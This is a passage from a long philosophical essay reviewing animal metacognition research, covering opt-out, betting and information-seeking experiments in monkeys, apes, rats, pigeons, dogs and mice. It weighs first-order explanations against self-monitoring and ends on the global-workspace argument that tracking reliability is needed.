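| 1 | 84% | 24% | 91% |
| 0.5 (hard) | 69% | 34% | 76% |
| 0 (no information) | 50% | 38% | 50% |

As the task gets harder, the animal declines more often. It is also more accurate on tests it chooses than on tests it has to take, unless the dots give it no information. The rule that produces these two results uses only the evidence about the dots, although experimenters usually take the results as signs of self-monitoring. The animal presses one button for dots that are clearly drifting right, another for dots that are clearly drifting left, and a third for anything in between. A machine that sorts apples into large, small and medium would rarely put a large apple among the small ones, but we wouldn't say it has doubts about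 the medium ones.

With means of +1 and −1, the chance of being right when the evidence is *x* is 1/(1 + e^(−2|*x*|)), which is 73% when *x* is 0.5. Cutoffs at 0.5 therefore earn the most food if the sure reward is worth 73% of the reward for a correct answer. An animal could find these cutoffs without calculating them, by trial and error, declining a little more or less often depending on which has earned more food.

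The distance of the evidence from zero can serve as a measure of confidence, because it carries information about how likely the animal is to be right. But it also reflects how clearly the dots are drifting, and behaviour in a single task can't show which of these the animal is using it to track.

### Rats that decline to classify a noise

This explanation could account for the results of Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal's 2007 experiment with rats. As Foote describes it, a rat heard a burst of noise lasting 2 to 8 seconds, then poked its nose into one hole to take a test or another to decline. In the test, it pressed one lever if the noise was short and another if it was long. A correct answer earned six food pellets, an error earned none and declining earned three. On a third of trials, the rat had to take the test. The rats declined more often after noises of medium length, which are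 hard to classify, and on these noises they did worse when they had to take the test than when they chose to.

A rat that guesses between the two levers earns three pellets on average, the same as for declining, so a rat with any ability to tell the noises apart would earn more on average by taking the test. *metacognition in the rat*, a critical post on LessWrong, makes this point and quotes the original paper's report that five of the eight rats rarely declined. The evidence for self-monitoring therefore comes from three rats, and these may have sorted the noises into short, medium and long, declining the medium ones. According to the post, this would also explain why they seem to have done no better than chance on the hardest forced tests. A rat that has heard a medium noise and can't decline has no reason to prefer either lever.

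The experiment also lacked some of the controls in Hampton's. Foote and Crystal did not test the rats with a new set of noises, so the rats may have learned which lengths to avoid. Shea and Heyes add that the hole for declining was still there on forced trials, though unlit, and rats could have done worse because they tried it by mistake.

In 2008, Smith and colleagues published a formal model of how associative learning alone could produce such results. In the model, training with the shortest and longest noises gives a rat a tendency to press the lever for each, and this tendency weakens exponentially as a noise becomes less like the training noise. Rewards for declining give the rat a weak tendency to decline, which is the same for every noise. The rat follows its strongest tendency, so it declines for noises in the middle, where the tendency to press either lever is weaker than the tendency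 to decline. Crystal and Foote, in *Metacognition in animals*, accept that low-level mechanisms like this are enough to explain the data from existing methods, and call for new methods.

Foote's new method let rats ask to hear a noise again, and on some trials made them hear it again. Foote reasoned that if rats know when they are doing badly, they will ask for repeats on their worst trials. Their accuracy on difficult noises should therefore be lower after requested repeats than after forced ones. Foote found this pattern and concluded that rats have metacognition.

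But the simple rule about evidence predicts the same pattern. Suppose the animal in the example asks for a repeat whenever its first evidence lies within 0.5 of zero, and then adds the two pieces of evidence. It will be right 85% of the time after repeats it asked for. If it has to hear every stimulus twice, it will be right 92% of the time, because those trials include the ones on which its first evidence was strong. A later account of the rat experiment, which the LessWrong post quotes, was more cautious than Foote's thesis. It described the data as mixed and as calling into question the earlier findings of metacognition in rats.

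Associative learning is a less convincing explanation of monkeys' behavior. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) argue in *Animal Metacognition* that it explains some of the field's important results poorly. In some experiments, monkeys received their rewards and timeouts only after a batch of trials, which makes it hard to link a particular stimulus and response to an outcome. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024) report in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* a consensus that simple associative learning cannot fully explain what primates do in these tests. The rule about evidence is harder to exclude, since a monkey that gets its rewards in batches can still learn whether declining more often brings more rewards overall.

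### Betting on an answer

In 2007, Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace let rhesus monkeys bet on answers they had already given. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a paper about an Arctic fox, describes their memory task. A monkey saw six pictures and then had to pick out the one that reappeared among nine. Before finding out whether it was right, it touched one of two symbols. The high-confidence symbol brought a large reward after a correct answer and nothing after an error, while the low-confidence symbol brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the high-confidence symbol more often after correct answers than after errors.

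These monkeys had learned to bet in perceptual tasks, and carried the skill over to the memory task. Hampton accepts that this transfer rules out cues tied to particular stimuli. But the monkeys also took longer over their wrong answers and tended to bet low after slow answers, so they might have learned to bet low whenever they were slow. Since slow answers tend to be wrong in many kinds of task, this habit would work in a new task without any assessment of memory.

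Monkeys can also decline tests of more complex memories. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* extends the opt-out test from single items to the order of events. The monkeys are therefore less likely to be responding only to whether one picture seems familiar, though they may still be responding to weak evidence about the order.

### Looking before choosing

Kornell and colleagues' monkeys also learned to ask for hints on problems they would otherwise have had to solve by trial and error. Apes look for missing information with much less training. In 2001, Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter hid food in tubes and let chimpanzees, orangutans and human children look into the tubes before choosing one. All three groups looked more often when they hadn't seen where the food went, and rhesus monkeys later did the same.

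An animal could behave like this if it simply looked around until it saw food, or if seeing someone hide the food gave it such a strong urge to reach for the tube that it didn't stop to look. Subias and colleagues review evidence against both explanations. When an experimenter shook the tube so that the food rattled, apes that could use the sound looked less. When looking took more effort, apes cut back on unnecessary looks but kept looking when they needed to. Better food should strengthen the urge to reach and so reduce looking, but apes looked unnecessarily more often when the food was better. Subias and colleagues add that apes might simply enjoy looking at good food.

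Perdue, Evans and Beran (2018), in *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools*, made looking harder. They hid food in one of five containers, whose lids three chimpanzees could lift with a plastic pipe. At first the experimenters gave them the pipe on every trial, and the chimpanzees used it even when they had just seen the food. The experimenters then made them choose between taking the pipe and pointing to a container immediately. With practice, all three took the pipe more often when they had seen only an empty container than when they had seen the food. After using the pipe, they chose correctly on 65 of 67 trials. In a final experiment with foods of different quality, they took the pipe if they didn't know where the best food was, even when they had seen a worse food. They were therefore doing more than pointing to any place where they had seen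 food.

Chimpanzees also look again when the evidence conflicts. In an experiment that Subias and colleagues describe, chimpanzees and children chose between two boxes with rewards of different sizes. The experimenters then turned the boxes to show another window, where a lens could make the larger reward look smaller. When the new view conflicted with their choice, the chimpanzees and five-year-olds looked into the boxes from above before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not.

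In 2025, Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues reported in *Science* that chimpanzees also revise a choice when they learn something that undercuts the evidence for it. For example, a rattle is good evidence that a box contains food until the chimpanzee learns that the box contains a stone. Revising a choice for this reason may only require the chimpanzee to realise that the stone could have made the noise, without thinking about its own belief.

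Results from capuchin monkeys have been less consistent. In one earlier study, four of five capuchins always looked, whether or not they had seen someone hide the food. Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, suggest that training may have taught the monkeys to look every time. The researchers also wanted to test whether capuchins know what kind of information they lack, which is difficult if the monkeys have only one way to look.

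Jordan and colleagues gave monkeys cups with an upper and a lower compartment. One cup held food in the top, one in the bottom and one in both, so the monkeys did best by choosing the cup with both. They could stand up to see into the top, or crouch to see the bottom through a transparent stand. All nine monkeys did well enough with transparent cups to go on to opaque ones, and they looked significantly more often with those. This selective looking could come from a simple habit of inspecting things they can't see into. The researchers would count it as stronger evidence of self-monitoring if a monkey stood up when it had missed the filling of the top and crouched when it had missed the bottom. They also had the monkeys find out whether a cup was open or sealed, because a search for anything other than food is harder to explain as ordinary foraging. Apes have passed a similar test by looking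 behind a barrier for the tool they needed.

### Risk and curiosity

An ape that looks into a tube seems to know that it doesn't know where the food is. Tomasello (2022), in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, concludes from 25 years of research that great apes monitor their uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, think that this behaviour requires only thoughts and feelings about the world.

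In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers accepts that monkeys and apes make flexible decisions and endorses Smith and colleagues' criticism of associative accounts, but he distinguishes controlling a mental process from representing it. Attention controls perception, for example, but paying attention to a sound does not require thinking about hearing. An animal might likewise control its decisions without thinking about them.

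Carruthers and Williams explain opting out as a response to risk. A macaque that has to judge which of two nearly equal lines is longer imagines making each response and foresees a timeout rather than food, so skipping the trial looks better. The monkey's feelings are about the likely outcomes of its actions, and it doesn't need to notice that it is uncertain. People who take the same tests say they skipped trials because they felt unsure, but Carruthers and Williams do not think this shows that awareness of uncertainty guides the choice. People are poor at identifying the causes of their behaviour, and the uncertainty itself could have led them to skip trials without their being aware of it.

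Capuchins provide some support for this explanation. At first they did not opt out of trials as macaques do, and some researchers inferred that they lacked metacognition. But the task had only two possible answers, so a guess was right half the time. When Michael Beran and colleagues increased the number of answers to six, so that a guess was right only one time in six, capuchins began to decline difficult trials. Their earlier failure to opt out may therefore have reflected tolerance of risk, as Carruthers had suggested. This doesn't show that capuchins lack self-monitoring, because an animal that monitors itself should also take more care when a guess is less likely to be right.

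Baboons show that an animal can respond to uncertainty simply to get rewards. In *Are monkeys sensitive to informativeness*, Reboul, Mascaro and colleagues (2022) showed baboons a shape, then a display with one to four matching shapes. Only one of the matching shapes earned food. A baboon could choose at once or wait until the correct shape turned yellow. The baboons chose without waiting more often when fewer shapes matched. This link disappeared in later experiments, when the researchers rewarded early choices only 70% of the time. The baboons could judge the risk just by seeing how many shapes matched.

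Experimenters can test directly in people whether opting out draws on the same abilities as judging one's own confidence. In 2019, Nicholson, Williams and colleagues gave autistic and non-autistic adults an opt-out task modelled on the animal experiments, and a second task in which they said how confident they were. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups. The autistic adults did as well as the others at opting out, but were worse at judging their confidence. People who were better at understanding other minds also tended to be better at judging their own confidence, but not at opting out. Carruthers and Williams take this as evidence that people judge their own states with some of the same abilities they use to understand others, and that opt-out tasks do not measure metacognition.

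The results suggest that success at opting out is poor evidence of declarative metacognition, which uses concepts of mental states. They do less to weaken the case for procedural metacognition, in which an animal responds to feelings of uncertainty. Carruthers and Williams acknowledge that there could be two separate capacities, but see little reason to think there are. They also find it odd that humans, who depend heavily on learning, judge their own knowledge so inaccurately if their ancestors already had an innate capacity for self-monitoring. This argument is weak because, as they point out themselves, an adaptation can persist without improving.

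Carruthers and Williams explain looking for information as a form of curiosity, which they describe as a feeling directed at a question about the world, such as where the food is. This feeling directly prompts actions that tend to answer the question. A chimpanzee that has seen only the worse food might keep looking because its question is where the better food is. It doesn't need to think that it lacks an answer. If curiosity were a desire for knowledge, as people usually describe it, the chimpanzee would need some idea of what knowledge is. Proust (2019) compares their account with one based on procedural metacognition. The two are hard to tell apart by watching an animal search, because they predict much the same behavior.

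### Memory and brain inactivation

To avoid risky tests, an animal needs some way to tell which ones are risky. The baboons could see the risk on the screen, but when Hampton's monkey chose between the flags, nothing on the screen indicated whether it had forgotten the picture. It still avoided tests it would have failed, even among tests with the same delay, so something that varied with its memory must have guided the choice.

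Shea and Heyes argue that this internal state represents the monkey's memory. The state varies with the strength of the memory, whichever picture is involved, and affects which flag the monkey touches. The monkey makes a mistake if it takes the test when it does not remember the picture, or escapes the test when it does. It therefore makes sense to say that the state's purpose is to keep track of memories. Shea and Heyes regard this as low-level metarepresentation that does not require concepts, similar to a computer keeping track of its own memory registers.

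Someone who shares Carruthers and Williams's view could reply that the monkey just tries to picture what it saw. If nothing comes to mind, it foresees getting no peanut and touches the escape flag. On this account, the monkey responds to the results of remembering without representing its memory. This would also explain why monkeys decline when they have been shown no image, so Hampton's controls cannot distinguish between the two descriptions.

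Brain inactivation can show whether remembering and judging one's memory depend on different processes. Kentaro Miyamoto and colleagues trained monkeys to bet on their memories, and the monkeys bet more when they were surer (American Association for the Advancement of Science, 2017). Brain scans showed that a region of the prefrontal cortex was active in these decisions. When the researchers inactivated it, the monkeys became worse at judging their memories, but their memory was unaffected. Subias and colleagues cite other studies in which damage to part of the prefrontal cortex had similarly separate effects on monkeys' judgements.

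These results count against the idea that good bets are a by-product of good memory. They are weaker evidence against a first-order rule, because applying a cutoff to the evidence is also a separate step. Suppose inactivation made the animal in the worked example lose its cutoffs, so that it declined 24% of trials at random. Its accuracy would stay at 84% on forced tests but fall from 91% to 84% on chosen tests. To an experimenter, this would look like impaired self-monitoring with intact perception, even though the animal had never monitored itself.

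Monkeys with intact brains can also misjudge their own performance. Subias and colleagues describe experiments in which indirect cues, such as how similar the pictures were, led monkeys to overestimate or underestimate how well they had done, so their judgements do not simply follow the strength of the memory. The monkeys may, like people, use imperfect cues to estimate how well they are doing, or they may have learned which kinds of test tend to bring a reward.

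### Transfer to new tasks

Shea and Heyes propose testing whether an animal can use what it has learned about its memory in new tasks. They are looking for evidence of consciousness, but the test is just as useful for studying self-monitoring. Hampton's monkey might have learned to track how its memory fades during a delay, without being able to apply this to anything else. If it can represent the state of its memory more generally, it should recognise a weak memory whatever has weakened it, and be able to use this information in a range of actions.

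To vary the cause of a weak memory, experimenters could first train a monkey with long and short delays, then keep the delay short but show some pictures very briefly. A monkey that monitors its memory should escape the test more often after the brief pictures. On these trials it would get the reward whichever picture it picked, so it could not learn during the experiment that brief pictures lead to failure. But it might already have learned from everyday life that a glimpse is unreliable. Shea and Heyes therefore suggest also weakening the memory directly with chemical or electrical interventions in the brain, because a monkey would have no experience of how these affect its chances of success.

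Experimenters could vary the action by replacing the flags with levers, or by rewarding the monkey for picking a picture it had not seen. The monkey would need time to learn the new rules, but should then keep avoiding the tests it would fail.

Transfer is important because the rule in the worked example consists of cutoffs for judging which way dots are drifting, which give no guidance about whether to bet on a remembered picture. An animal that does both well without further training must be using something the two tasks have in common. This could be how likely it is to be right, but it could also be how slowly it has answered, which is the problem with Kornell and colleagues' experiment. Making the animal decide before it sees the test removes that cue. In later work, macaques that had learned to decline hard perceptual trials also declined harder memory tests more often when they had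 to decide in advance. Hampton concludes that some monkey behavior appears to rest on introspection.

Such results make first-order explanations less plausible but do not rule them out. An expectation of failure could also arise in many tasks, and Carruthers and Williams would say that it is about what will happen rather than about the animal's mind. Shea and Heyes acknowledge that a monkey could pass all their tests because its memory drives its choices, without understanding that memory as a memory. This would count as self-monitoring if that requires only a low-level internal signal that tracks memory, but not if it requires a judgement about what one knows.

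If the first-order accounts are right, monkeys and apes may have access to information without self-monitoring, even though they pass tests meant to reveal self-monitoring. A chimpanzee that gives up an immediate choice to look for the better food would be combining what it has seen, what it wants and what it can do with a tool, without keeping track of its own knowledge. Animals that pass these tests could then support the access-only thesis, so it would no longer have to rely on animals that fail them.

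## Animals that use information but fail tests of self-monitoring

Several species fail tests of self-monitoring even though they can use the information the tests are about. These failures are the most direct evidence that an animal can have access to information without self-monitoring. But an animal that does monitor itself could also fail, for example because it doesn't mind being wrong, so the strength of the evidence depends on the details of each failure.

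### Pigeons that don't escape or look

In Inman and Shettleworth's 1999 experiment, pigeons did not escape memory tests more often after long delays when they had to decide before seeing the stimuli. *Information Seeking in Animals* (Roberts, McMillan and colleagues, 2012) also compares the birds' accuracy on tests they chose to take and tests they were forced to take. If a bird escapes when it has forgotten, its advantage on chosen tests should grow with the delay. Some pigeons were more accurate on chosen tests when they could see the stimuli before deciding, but their advantage did not grow with the delay. No bird was clearly more accurate on chosen tests when it had to decide in advance. Sutton and Shettleworth's 2008 experiments, including one in which pigeons rated their confidence after answering, also found no overall sign of self-monitoring, though individual birds occasionally showed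 the expected pattern.

However, the pigeons had little to gain from monitoring their memory. Suppose a bird in the 1999 experiment remembers the sample on half the trials and guesses among the three stimuli on the rest. If it always takes the test, it is right two thirds of the time and, at six pellets per correct answer, averages four pellets per trial. If it escapes exactly when it has forgotten, for a sure three pellets, it averages four and a half. Monitoring its memory perfectly would therefore gain the bird half a pellet per trial and spare it a few timeouts.

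In 2009, Roberts and colleagues tested whether pigeons would look at a sample before a test. A pigeon could peck a triangle to see a red or green sample for five seconds before choosing the matching colour, or peck a circle to go straight to the choice between the two colours. It earned food on about 90% of trials if it looked at the sample, and on 50% if it didn't. The pigeons chose to look on about 20% of trials at first, and soon on almost none.

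The pigeons may have skipped the sample because looking took five seconds, so their choice doesn't necessarily show that they don't notice their own ignorance. When the researchers added a five-second wait after the circle, the pigeons looked on about half of the trials, and when the wait was 7.5 seconds they strongly preferred to look. When the researchers removed the wait, the pigeons began to skip the sample again. But impatience doesn't fully explain the results, because in another version seeing the sample took only one extra peck, and the pigeons still looked on just half of the trials, with no improvement over 20 sessions.

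Roberts and colleagues later made guessing take more effort. They trained five pigeons to peck a central key, which gave them food and lit up in a colour that indicated which side key to peck next. When the central key stopped giving food, the birds pecked it on only 21% of trials. On the rest they went straight to a side key and got food half the time. The researchers then gradually raised the number of pecks needed to choose a side key from one to 20, and made sure that guessing did not bring food any sooner. The birds then pecked the central key on 87.5% of trials, after which they chose the correct side 98% of the time. Five control birds, for which the colour did not indicate the correct side, pecked the central key on only 31% of trials.

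The pigeons' earlier failure to look was therefore partly because guessing had so little downside. But neither the failure nor the later success is much evidence about self-monitoring, because the pigeons were equally ignorant at the start of every trial. A bird could learn to look simply because looking led to more food. To test whether an animal tracks what it knows, experimenters need to compare trials on which it already has the information with trials on which it doesn't. One of the 2009 experiments came closer to this by offering pigeons a reminder when their memory of the sample was weak, and there too they showed no sign of monitoring their memory.

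### Pigeons that pass

Pigeons have done better in other experiments. Castro and Wasserman (2013), in *Information-seeking behavior*, trained pigeons to tell displays of identical items from displays of different ones. Each display had 12, four or two items, and those with fewer were harder to judge. The pigeons could then peck an "Information" button, which added items to the display, or a "Go" button, which took them straight to their answer. They chose "Information" more often when the task was harder.

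A pigeon could do this without monitoring itself, by learning to peck "Information" whenever the display showed few items. That rule would be less useful in the later, new tasks, which involved judging brightness and size. Some birds quickly used the button appropriately in these tasks too, and one of the four pigeons succeeded in both, according to *Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals* (2023), a review and meta-analysis. That pigeon's behaviour is harder to explain without self-monitoring, but the evidence comes from a single bird.

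Iwasaki and colleagues had pigeons peck three items in a fixed order, with hints available on some trials. In each of two experiments, two of four birds asked for hints more often when they knew the sequence less well. In the first, the hint button appeared alongside the items, so a bird might have pecked it because none of the items attracted it strongly. In the second, the bird had to choose before it saw the items, but the colour of the key that started the trial indicated whether the sequence would be familiar or new. The researchers point out that they had never trained the birds to associate these colours with choosing a hint. Even so, the birds could tell from the colour which trials would be hard, so they may not have needed to consult their memory.

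In a 2011 experiment, pigeons had to remember whether a light had lasted two or eight seconds, and to decide before the test whether to take it. At first they were no more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they were forced to take. After much more training, they were more accurate on chosen tests, and two birds also declined the test more often after a ten-second delay. Iwasaki and colleagues note that the extra training gave the birds time to learn that declining was more rewarding after long delays. This doesn't explain their greater accuracy on chosen tests, but a habit of declining whenever the evidence is weak would explain it.

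The 2023 meta-analysis combines 11 papers on opting out in pigeons, rats, large-billed crows and bees. On average, these animals were 6 percentage points more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, and they declined the hardest tests 30 points more often than the easiest. When the reviewers averaged the two scores, every study except Inman and Shettleworth's had a significantly positive result. They conclude that all four kinds of animal can monitor uncertainty, but acknowledge that simpler mechanisms might explain the results.

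This caveat matters because the imaginary animal that judges drifting dots and declines whenever its evidence is weak would produce nearly the same numbers. Across the three difficulty levels at which the dots carry any information, it is about 5 percentage points more accurate on tests it chooses to take than on tests it is forced to take. It also declines tests at the hardest of these levels 28 points more often than at the easiest.

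The pigeon results therefore don't fully support either side. Pigeons fail the better-controlled memory tests, but some pass other tests, and most of those passes have a plausible explanation that doesn't involve self-monitoring.

### Capuchins

Capuchins are a useful comparison with macaques because both are monkeys and can take the same tests. Hampton notes that capuchins are much less likely than rhesus monkeys to behave as if monitoring themselves. In a 2009 experiment by Michael Beran and colleagues, capuchins had to judge whether a display was dense or sparse. They rarely or never declined the difficult displays in between, although they could learn to use a "middle" response for them.

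This contrast suggests that declining a hard trial requires more than sorting displays into three groups, since the capuchins could do that. They seem to have lacked either a sense of doubt or a reason to act on it. Capuchins did begin to decline difficult trials in the later experiment with six possible answers, which suggests that at least part of the problem was the lack of a reason.

Other results for capuchins are also mixed. In a 2009 memory experiment by Kazuo Fujita, described by Roberts and colleagues, one of two capuchins escaped more often after longer delays and did increasingly better on tests it chose to take than on tests it was forced to take. It also escaped more often when there had been no sample to remember. Subias and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether capuchins monitor themselves, so capuchins are a weak example of a species that lacks self-monitoring.

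### Dogs, rats and a fox

In early experiments, dogs rarely looked for information they lacked. Juliane Bräuer, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello trained dogs to choose between two boxes by pressing a lever. The dogs chose correctly on about 90% of trials when they had seen someone put food in a box. When they had not, they almost never looked or sniffed through the window available in each box, and they did no better than chance.

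Another group of dogs learned that food was always under the box with a white side. When the experimenters turned the boxes so that the white side faced away, no dog walked around to look for it. The experimenters then led the dogs on a leash to where they could see the white side, and the dogs chose well from there. But when the dogs went back to the original starting place, they again failed to walk around.

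Belger and Bräuer (2018), in *Metacognition in dogs*, suspected that training had made the dogs' choices automatic, so they used a task that needed no lever or colour rule. An experimenter hid a reward behind one of two V-shaped fences, and the dog had to walk around the correct fence to get it. Before choosing, the dog could look or sniff through a two-centimetre gap at the point of each V. In the first of three experiments, 24 dogs searched for food and 24 for a favourite toy. To take part, a dog had to show that it could fetch the reward without checking the gap, so the training had not taught it to check.

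*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports that dogs were more likely to look through the gap when they had not seen where the reward went. They may have done this out of curiosity about where the reward was, without registering that they didn't know. But the result shows that the earlier failures were not a fixed limit of the species. The experiments with boxes gave good evidence that dogs remember where food is. They also seemed to give good evidence that dogs don't know when they lack this information, but that conclusion depended on the training.

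Rats have also failed to look for information in one task but sought it in another. Roberts and colleagues taught five rats to turn left or right in a maze according to whether a panel was black or white, and then gradually hid the panel behind a barrier. No rat reared up to look over it, and their choices fell to chance. In a second maze, nine rats could choose between a side where panels indicated the way to food and a side where they didn't. They chose the informative side on 89% of trials, even though both sides had given equal rewards in training. The researchers suggest that animals may be drawn to signals that predict food, without any sense of needing them.

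*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* reports on a single arctic fox, and its results have little bearing on the access-only thesis. The fox had to open one of two compartments in a box, and could rear up to see inside first. It looked no more often when it had not seen where the food went than when it had, but it also chose no more accurately when it had seen. In a second experiment, it never looked, and did worse than chance whether or not it had seen the food go in. The fox was about 13 years old and had never been in an experiment before. Because it showed no sign of using what it had seen, its failure to look when it had not seen the food is not evidence of access without self-monitoring.

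### Mice that ask for hints they don't need

The most recent failure is more informative because the animals used the information they asked for. In *Information-seeking behavior in mice (Mus musculus) during visual discriminations* (2026), Yuya Hataji and Kazuhiro Goto trained six mice to choose between images on a touchscreen. A mouse could answer directly or ask for a hint that indicated the correct image. The mice often used hints successfully, and in one experiment they asked for more hints when the images were harder to tell apart.

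The researchers then varied whether the mice needed a hint. The mice often asked for one when the correct answer was already visible, and they did not consistently ask more often when the two images were identical and only a hint could identify the correct one.

The unnecessary requests alone are weak evidence against self-monitoring. People also check things they already know, such as whether their passport is in their bag, and apes sometimes look again into a tube after watching someone put food in it. If asking for a hint has little downside, an animal that monitors itself might ask for one to be safe. Such caution less easily explains why the mice did not ask more often when they could only guess.

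Hataji and Goto think that previous learning and competition between the available responses may have influenced the mice. For example, if the two identical images looked like one that had earned a reward before, a mouse might have had a strong urge to touch one of them and so ignored the hint button. This explanation fits either a lack of self-monitoring or a weak form of it that a stronger habit overrides. The study shows fairly clearly that using a hint well and knowing when one needs it are different abilities, but it doesn't establish whether mice lack the second altogether.

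### How much a failure shows

Suppose that a species that monitors itself would fail a given test 40% of the time, and a species that doesn't would fail it 95% of the time. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, one failure raises the probability that the species lacks self-monitoring to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. The failure is evidence against self-monitoring, but it leaves about a 30% chance that the species monitors itself.

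A second failure would raise the probability to 85%, but only if the two failures were independent. If matching tasks overload a pigeon's working memory, as Iwasaki and colleagues suspect, pigeons may fail two of them for that same reason, and the second failure would add little evidence. A single failure on a fairer test, one that a self-monitoring species would fail only 10% of the time, would raise the probability to about 90%.

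A pass is stronger evidence than a failure under the original numbers. It would make it 92% likely that the species monitors itself, and even after one failure and one pass, the probability that it doesn't would be only 17%. But these figures assume that a species without self-monitoring almost never passes. If such a species instead passes half the time by responding to weak evidence, one failure raises the probability that it lacks self-monitoring to only 56%, and one failure and one pass leave it at 51%, almost where it started. Explaining the macaques' successes this way therefore also weakens the evidence from the pigeons' failures.

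The 40% in this example covers all the other reasons an animal might fail, and experimenters can check for some of them. Sutton and Shettleworth first made sure that their pigeons preferred a small, certain reward to a large, unlikely one, so attitude to risk is a less likely explanation for the pigeons' results than for the capuchins'. Experimenters can also penalize errors more heavily, as Roberts and colleagues did, or choose an action that comes naturally to the animal, as Belger and Bräuer did.

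Working memory is harder to rule out. In a 2013 experiment that Iwasaki and colleagues cite, macaques did a second task at the same time as a perceptual one. The second task disrupted their uncertainty responses but not their perceptual judgements. So even a species that normally passes tests of self-monitoring can temporarily fail to respond to its own uncertainty while still using information. A demanding task could hide self-monitoring in a pigeon in the same way.

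### Access and failure in the same animal

The access-only thesis needs good evidence of access and a well-controlled failure of self-monitoring in the same species, and preferably in the same task. Otherwise, the animals that have access may not be the ones that fail. In crows, for example, the two findings come from different species. Carrion crows could report a faint stimulus using a rule that arrived later, while large-billed crows failed to show self-monitoring when they had to decide whether to take a memory test before seeing it. The large-billed crows escaped the test more often after long delays, but Iwasaki and colleagues point out that they could have been responding to the length of the delay.

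The table sets out both kinds of evidence for each species. "Gap" marks evidence that these studies do not provide.

| Species | Evidence of access | Evidence about self-monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaque | Uses a visible cue to find a reward elsewhere; reports faint stimuli | Passes many tests, perhaps by simpler means |
| Capuchin | Sorts displays by density. Gap: several uses of the same information | Rarely declines hard trials unless guessing is risky |
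| Dog | Remembers where food is. Gap: several uses | Fails to look in two trained tasks, but looks when needed in a more natural one |
| Arctic fox | Gap: did no better after seeing where the food went | One animal, which did not look more when it needed to |
| Rat | Uses a panel to choose a path. Gap: several uses | Some decline hard tests; none looked over a barrier |
| Mouse | Uses hints to choose an image. Gap: several uses | Asks for hints without regard to need |
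| Pigeon | Matches remembered colours; learns sequences. Gap: several uses of one memory | Fails to decline memory tests in advance; some birds seek hints when needed |
| Carrion crow | Reports a stimulus in either of two ways, using a later rule | Gap |
| Large-billed crow | Matches remembered stimuli. Gap: several uses | Fails to show self-monitoring before a test |

No species in the table has strong evidence in both columns. Pigeons come closest to a well-controlled failure, but the evidence that they have access is weak, and the failure may weaken it further. If a pigeon had the remembered colour available before the test, it could learn to escape whenever no colour came to mind, without thinking about its memory. Its failure to learn this may mean that the memory becomes usable only when the matching colour appears and attracts a peck. In that case, the pigeon would lack both self-monitoring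 and access to the colour during the delay, so it would not be an example of access without self-monitoring.

A better experiment would test access to information and self-monitoring in the same trials. A pigeon could see a coloured sample and, after a delay, a signal to peck the same colour, peck a different colour, or go to a place it has learned to associate with the colour. Because it would not know in advance which response it needed, it would have to keep the colour available for all three. On some trials, it could decline the test before the signal appeared, for a reward large enough to make declining worthwhile whenever it had forgotten the colour.

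The experimenters would first need to show that the pigeon declines when a visible cue, such as a coloured light, indicates poor odds, and that macaques can pass the same test. If the pigeon then used the colour in all three ways but declined just as often when it remembered as when it had forgotten, neither impatience nor a lack of access would easily explain the result.

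## Whether information can be available without any monitoring

An experiment like this could find access without self-monitoring only if such access is possible, and some theorists doubt that it is. They think information can't be available for many uses unless something in the animal also registers how reliable it is. If they are right, every animal with access monitors itself to some degree, and the pigeons that don't decline memory tests must fail to do so for some reason other than a lack of self-monitoring.

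### Weighing information by its reliability

Shea and Frith argued in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition* (2019) that whatever enters the workspace carries a measure of confidence, an estimate of how likely it is to be correct. In one of their examples, a shopper considers buying a Hershey bar for a nephew. The shopper remembers that the nephew likes candy bars but is allergic to nuts, doesn't know whether the bar is free of nuts, and is sure of feeling regret if the boy has a reaction. The shopper decides against the bar because the belief that it is safe is so uncertain.

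1. A workspace brings together information from perception, memory, emotion and the control of movement, and some of this information conflicts.
2. To resolve the conflicts well, an animal has to give reliable information more weight than unreliable information.
3. It can do this only if each item comes with a signal of its reliability that the workspace can use.
4. A signal of how reliable one's own information is counts as self-monitoring.
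5. So an animal whose workspace works well monitors itself.

There is little to dispute in the opening premise, since a workspace exists to combine information. Weighting information by its reliability also has a real benefit, as a simple example shows. Suppose an animal judges the width of a stick by sight and by touch. Sight gives 50 millimetres, with errors that have a standard deviation of 2, and touch gives 56, with errors that have a standard deviation of 4. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each sense by its precision, 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. The precisions are 1/4 and 1/16, so sight gets four fifths of the weight and touch one fifth. The estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 56 = 51.2 millimetres, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. A plain average would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, worse than the 2 from sight alone.

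But if an animal always ignored touch, its estimates would have a standard deviation of 2.0, which is not much worse than the best possible. It would do badly in dim light, but it might get by for much of its life. Shea and Frith accept that a system could reason and make decisions without tracking reliability. They claim only that its decisions would be worse, and that the benefits of tracking confidence outweigh the drawbacks, so we should expect brains to do it. This makes access without monitoring unlikely but not impossible.

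They also think the workspace needs a common scale, because sounds and memories come in different units. One solution is the standard score, (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, which makes signals comparable by expressing how far a signal *x* is from its average *μ* as a multiple of its standard deviation *σ*, a measure of how much it usually varies. A sound 6 decibels above average, where the standard deviation is 3, scores 2. A light 10 units above average, where the standard deviation is 10, scores 1.

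### Weighting that the animal cannot use for anything else

A circuit can weight information correctly by its reliability without having a signal of reliability that the workspace can use, and this is the weak point in the argument. Suppose sight and touch both send pulses to the same circuit, and each pulse is a separate, rough reading of the stick's width. Sight sends eight pulses that average 50 millimetres, and touch sends two that average 56. The circuit averages all ten and gets (8 × 50 + 2 × 56)/10 = 51.2 millimetres, the same answer as before. (If single readings have a standard deviation of about 5.7, the average of eight has one of 2 and the average of two has one of 4, as in the example.) In dim light, sight would send fewer pulses and so count for less.

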